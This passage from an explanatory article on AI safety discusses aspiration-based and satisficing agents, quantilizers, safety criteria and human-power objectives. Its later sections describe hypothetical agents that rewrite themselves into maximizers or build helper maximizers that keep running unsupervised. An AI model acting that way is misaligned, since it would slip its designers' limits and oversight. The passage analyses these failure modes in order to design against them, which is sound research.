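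- **Disordering potential:** How unpredictable could the agent make the world from the next state, through a fault or on purpose? The measure is the entropy of future events under the most disruptive policy. A robot with an open tin of paint has a higher potential than one with a closed tin.
- **Deviation from a default:** How much does the agent's behavior differ from a default policy, such as one it learned by watching people do similar tasks?
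- **Variance:** How widely will the total vary around its average? This criterion would favor walking to the market over taking the bus.

They advise against always choosing the action with the best safety score, because that would again mean maximizing an imperfect measure. Instead, the agent adds up the weighted criteria to get a loss L(a), and chooses action a with a probability proportional to exp(−β · L(a)). If two actions differ in loss by 1, the safer one is 2.7 times as likely when β is 1, but about 22,000 times as likely when β is 10. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) studies a rule of this type for choosing high-valued states, and proves that as the parameter corresponding to β grows, the probability that the chosen state exceeds any given value below the maximum approaches 1. The randomness therefore protects against a flawed safety score only if β is fairly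 small.

Simple criteria can also fail because they look only one step ahead. Suppose a robot has seven days to collect 14 apples and can harvest or eat up to six each day. One plausible criterion keeps the remaining target close to the middle of the range the robot can still reach. If the robot follows it strictly, it harvests six apples on each of the first two days, two on the third and none after that. Another criterion prefers the smallest action each day, so the robot does nothing for four days and then harvests two, six and six apples. Both criteria are meant to prevent extreme actions, but neither leads to the moderate plan of two apples a day. Disordering potential takes later steps into account, although it may miss other problems.

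### When only the average is acceptable

Suppose one action yields 2, another yields 10, and the target is an expected total between 4 and 6. If the agent chooses the second action with probability p, its expected total is

2 · (1 − p) + 10 · p = 2 + 8p,

which is between 4 and 6 when p is between 1/4 and 1/2. Every such policy fulfills the aspiration, yet the actual total is always 2 or 10 and never falls in the range.

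This is harmless when the task recurs and the errors can average out. If the numbers are apples per week and p is 3/8, a household gets an average of five a week, or about 260 a year, with a standard deviation of about 28. Errors in global warming can't average out this way. A coin toss between ten degrees of cooling and twelve degrees of warming has an expected result of one degree of warming, which is within the range in SatisfIA's example. Such a policy meets the specification but fails a user who cares about each outcome.

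A designer can add a constraint on the outcomes themselves. A new quantity equals 1 if the final total is between 4 and 6, and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is the probability of an acceptable outcome, and the aspiration set can require this to be at least 0.9. Dima and colleagues point out that their method covers such goals. With only the two actions above, the probability is 0, so the goal is impossible and the agent can report this instead of gambling. If a third action yields 5, the agent has to choose it at least 90% of the time, whereas the original goal allowed the agent to ignore it. However, the final state has to record the total, so the planner may need many more states.

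Limiting the variance would also exclude the gamble, since the standard deviation is at least 3.46 for every p between 1/4 and 1/2. But a limit on variance doesn't define a convex set. Always choosing 2 and always choosing 10 both have zero variance, but a mixture of the two does not. The expected squared distance from 5 avoids this problem because it is another expected value. It is 9 for the first action, 25 for the second and somewhere in between for any mixture, so a limit of 4 excludes both actions and every mixture of them.

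A designer might also want to limit extreme totals. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) studies how to plan for properties of the whole distribution, including the average of its lowest or highest totals. In the example, the lowest tenth of totals averages 2 and the highest tenth averages 10, so requiring both averages to be between 4 and 6 would rule out the gamble. The paper's methods maximize such a property, and a designer would have to adapt them to keep it within a range.

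### Satisficing and quantilizers

The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term "satisficing" in the 1950s for looking for an option that is good enough instead of the best one. In the framework of Dima and colleagues, a satisficer has a single quantity and accepts any total from a threshold up to the highest possible. Maximizing the quantity therefore also satisfies the goal, unless the range is given an upper limit below the maximum.

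Someone still has to choose the threshold. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) tests a learner that judges each action by how often it has tried that action and how far the results lie above or below the threshold. If the threshold is too high, the learner never settles on an action. The economist Reinhard Selten developed a theory of how people adjust their thresholds for several goals over time, but *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (2026) points out that he left open where the initial thresholds come from. The paper also cites an analysis of 98 programs that computer science students wrote for two search and optimization problems. The programs generally stopped searching on one variable once its value was good enough, but often changed what counted as good enough along the way.

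Aspiration sets don't remove this difficulty, and their limits are as sharp as any cut-off for "near". But calculating the possible totals before the agent acts shows the user which ranges are achievable.

A quantilizer limits optimization in another way. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, announced the idea, which comes from MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor. The motivating example is an agent that has to make money on the stock market and gives no weight to whether it causes a crash. The designer supplies a base distribution of actions, such as those that human traders take. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility and draws one at random from the top fraction q of the distribution.

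A quantilizer can make no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If human traders would cause a crash once in 100,000 tries and q is 0.01, the quantilizer causes one at most once in 1,000 tries. But if they would cause one once in 100 tries, the limit on the probability of a crash is 100%, which offers no protection. Dima and colleagues also value randomness, but they combine it with explicit safety criteria, so they don't rely entirely on harmful actions being rare.

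*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expresses doubt that satisficers or quantilizers are worth using, because they restrict an agent's planning in every task, which lowers its performance. How much this matters depends on the user's goal. A household that needs ten apples loses nothing if the agent doesn't try for an eleventh, but any limit on the search works against a company that wants the fastest possible chip. No range of acceptable speeds fully expresses the company's goal.

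### Agents that create maximizers

An agent that doesn't maximize may still create something that does. Stuart Armstrong raised this objection in 2011 in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. A maximizer achieves at least as much expected utility as a satisficer, so it can reach any threshold that a satisficer can. If planning the task is complicated and rewriting its own code is easy, a satisficer may find it simplest to turn itself into a maximizer.

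A commenter, BruceyB, described a case in which a satisficer can succeed only by rewriting itself as a maximizer. The satisficer needs an expected total of nine paperclips and enters a game show. If it loses a coin toss, it gets eight. If it wins, it can take nine or hold out for ten. A satisficer would take the nine, so its expected total before the toss is only 8.5. A maximizer would hold out for ten, giving an expected total of nine, so the satisficer has to become one before the toss.

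Another commenter observed that an agent that chooses its whole strategy in advance could plan to refuse the 9. The algorithm of Dima and colleagues also avoids the trap, because it updates the target. Before the toss, the possible expected totals run from 8.5 to 9, and the agent aims for 9, the top of the range. If it wins, it aims for the top of the new range, 10.

The game show example doesn't cover delegation. Several commenters warned that a satisficer could build a maximizer to help it, and that the maximizer might keep running unsupervised after the satisficer reached its threshold. One proposed a goal with both a lower and an upper limit, such as more than eight but fewer than eleven expected paperclips. An agent with this goal has a reason not to build a paperclip maximizer, because the maximizer would exceed the upper limit.

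Setting both a lower and an upper limit on an expected total does not rule out extreme actions. Suppose the agent needs ten apples on average and could build a machine that would produce a million. Launching the machine with a probability of 1 in 100,000, and otherwise doing nothing, gives an expected total of exactly ten. Requiring an acceptable outcome with a probability of at least 0.9 would exclude this gamble. But that requirement sets no upper limit on the probability, so Armstrong's objection applies again, because a helper that maximizes the probability would satisfy the requirement. Capping the probability at 0.95 would force the agent to fail on purpose at least one time in 20.

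The SatisfIA researchers want to hard-code the decision algorithm so that the agent can't learn to maximize, but they acknowledge that it could still build or hire another system that maximizes. The rule against maximizing would have to cover causing others to maximize, a question they have left outside the project for now. Criteria that discourage an agent from gaining power could make it less likely to build a powerful helper. Heitzig also regards ranges as a possible ingredient of safety, not a complete solution. A goal of a few trillion paperclips is limited but could still bring an agent into conflict with people, and Heitzig thinks an agent should refuse such a task.

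Heitzig's more recent work returns to an objective function. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose that AI systems should increase people's power, meaning their ability to pursue many different goals. The agent maximizes a measure of this power only "softly", so it doesn't always choose the highest-scoring action. Heitzig and Potham (2026) keep this approach and use a measure that penalizes inequality and risk. Such an agent doesn't need to know each person's goal, but it again has a single number to increase, so its safety depends on how well that number measures human power and how strongly the agent pursues it.
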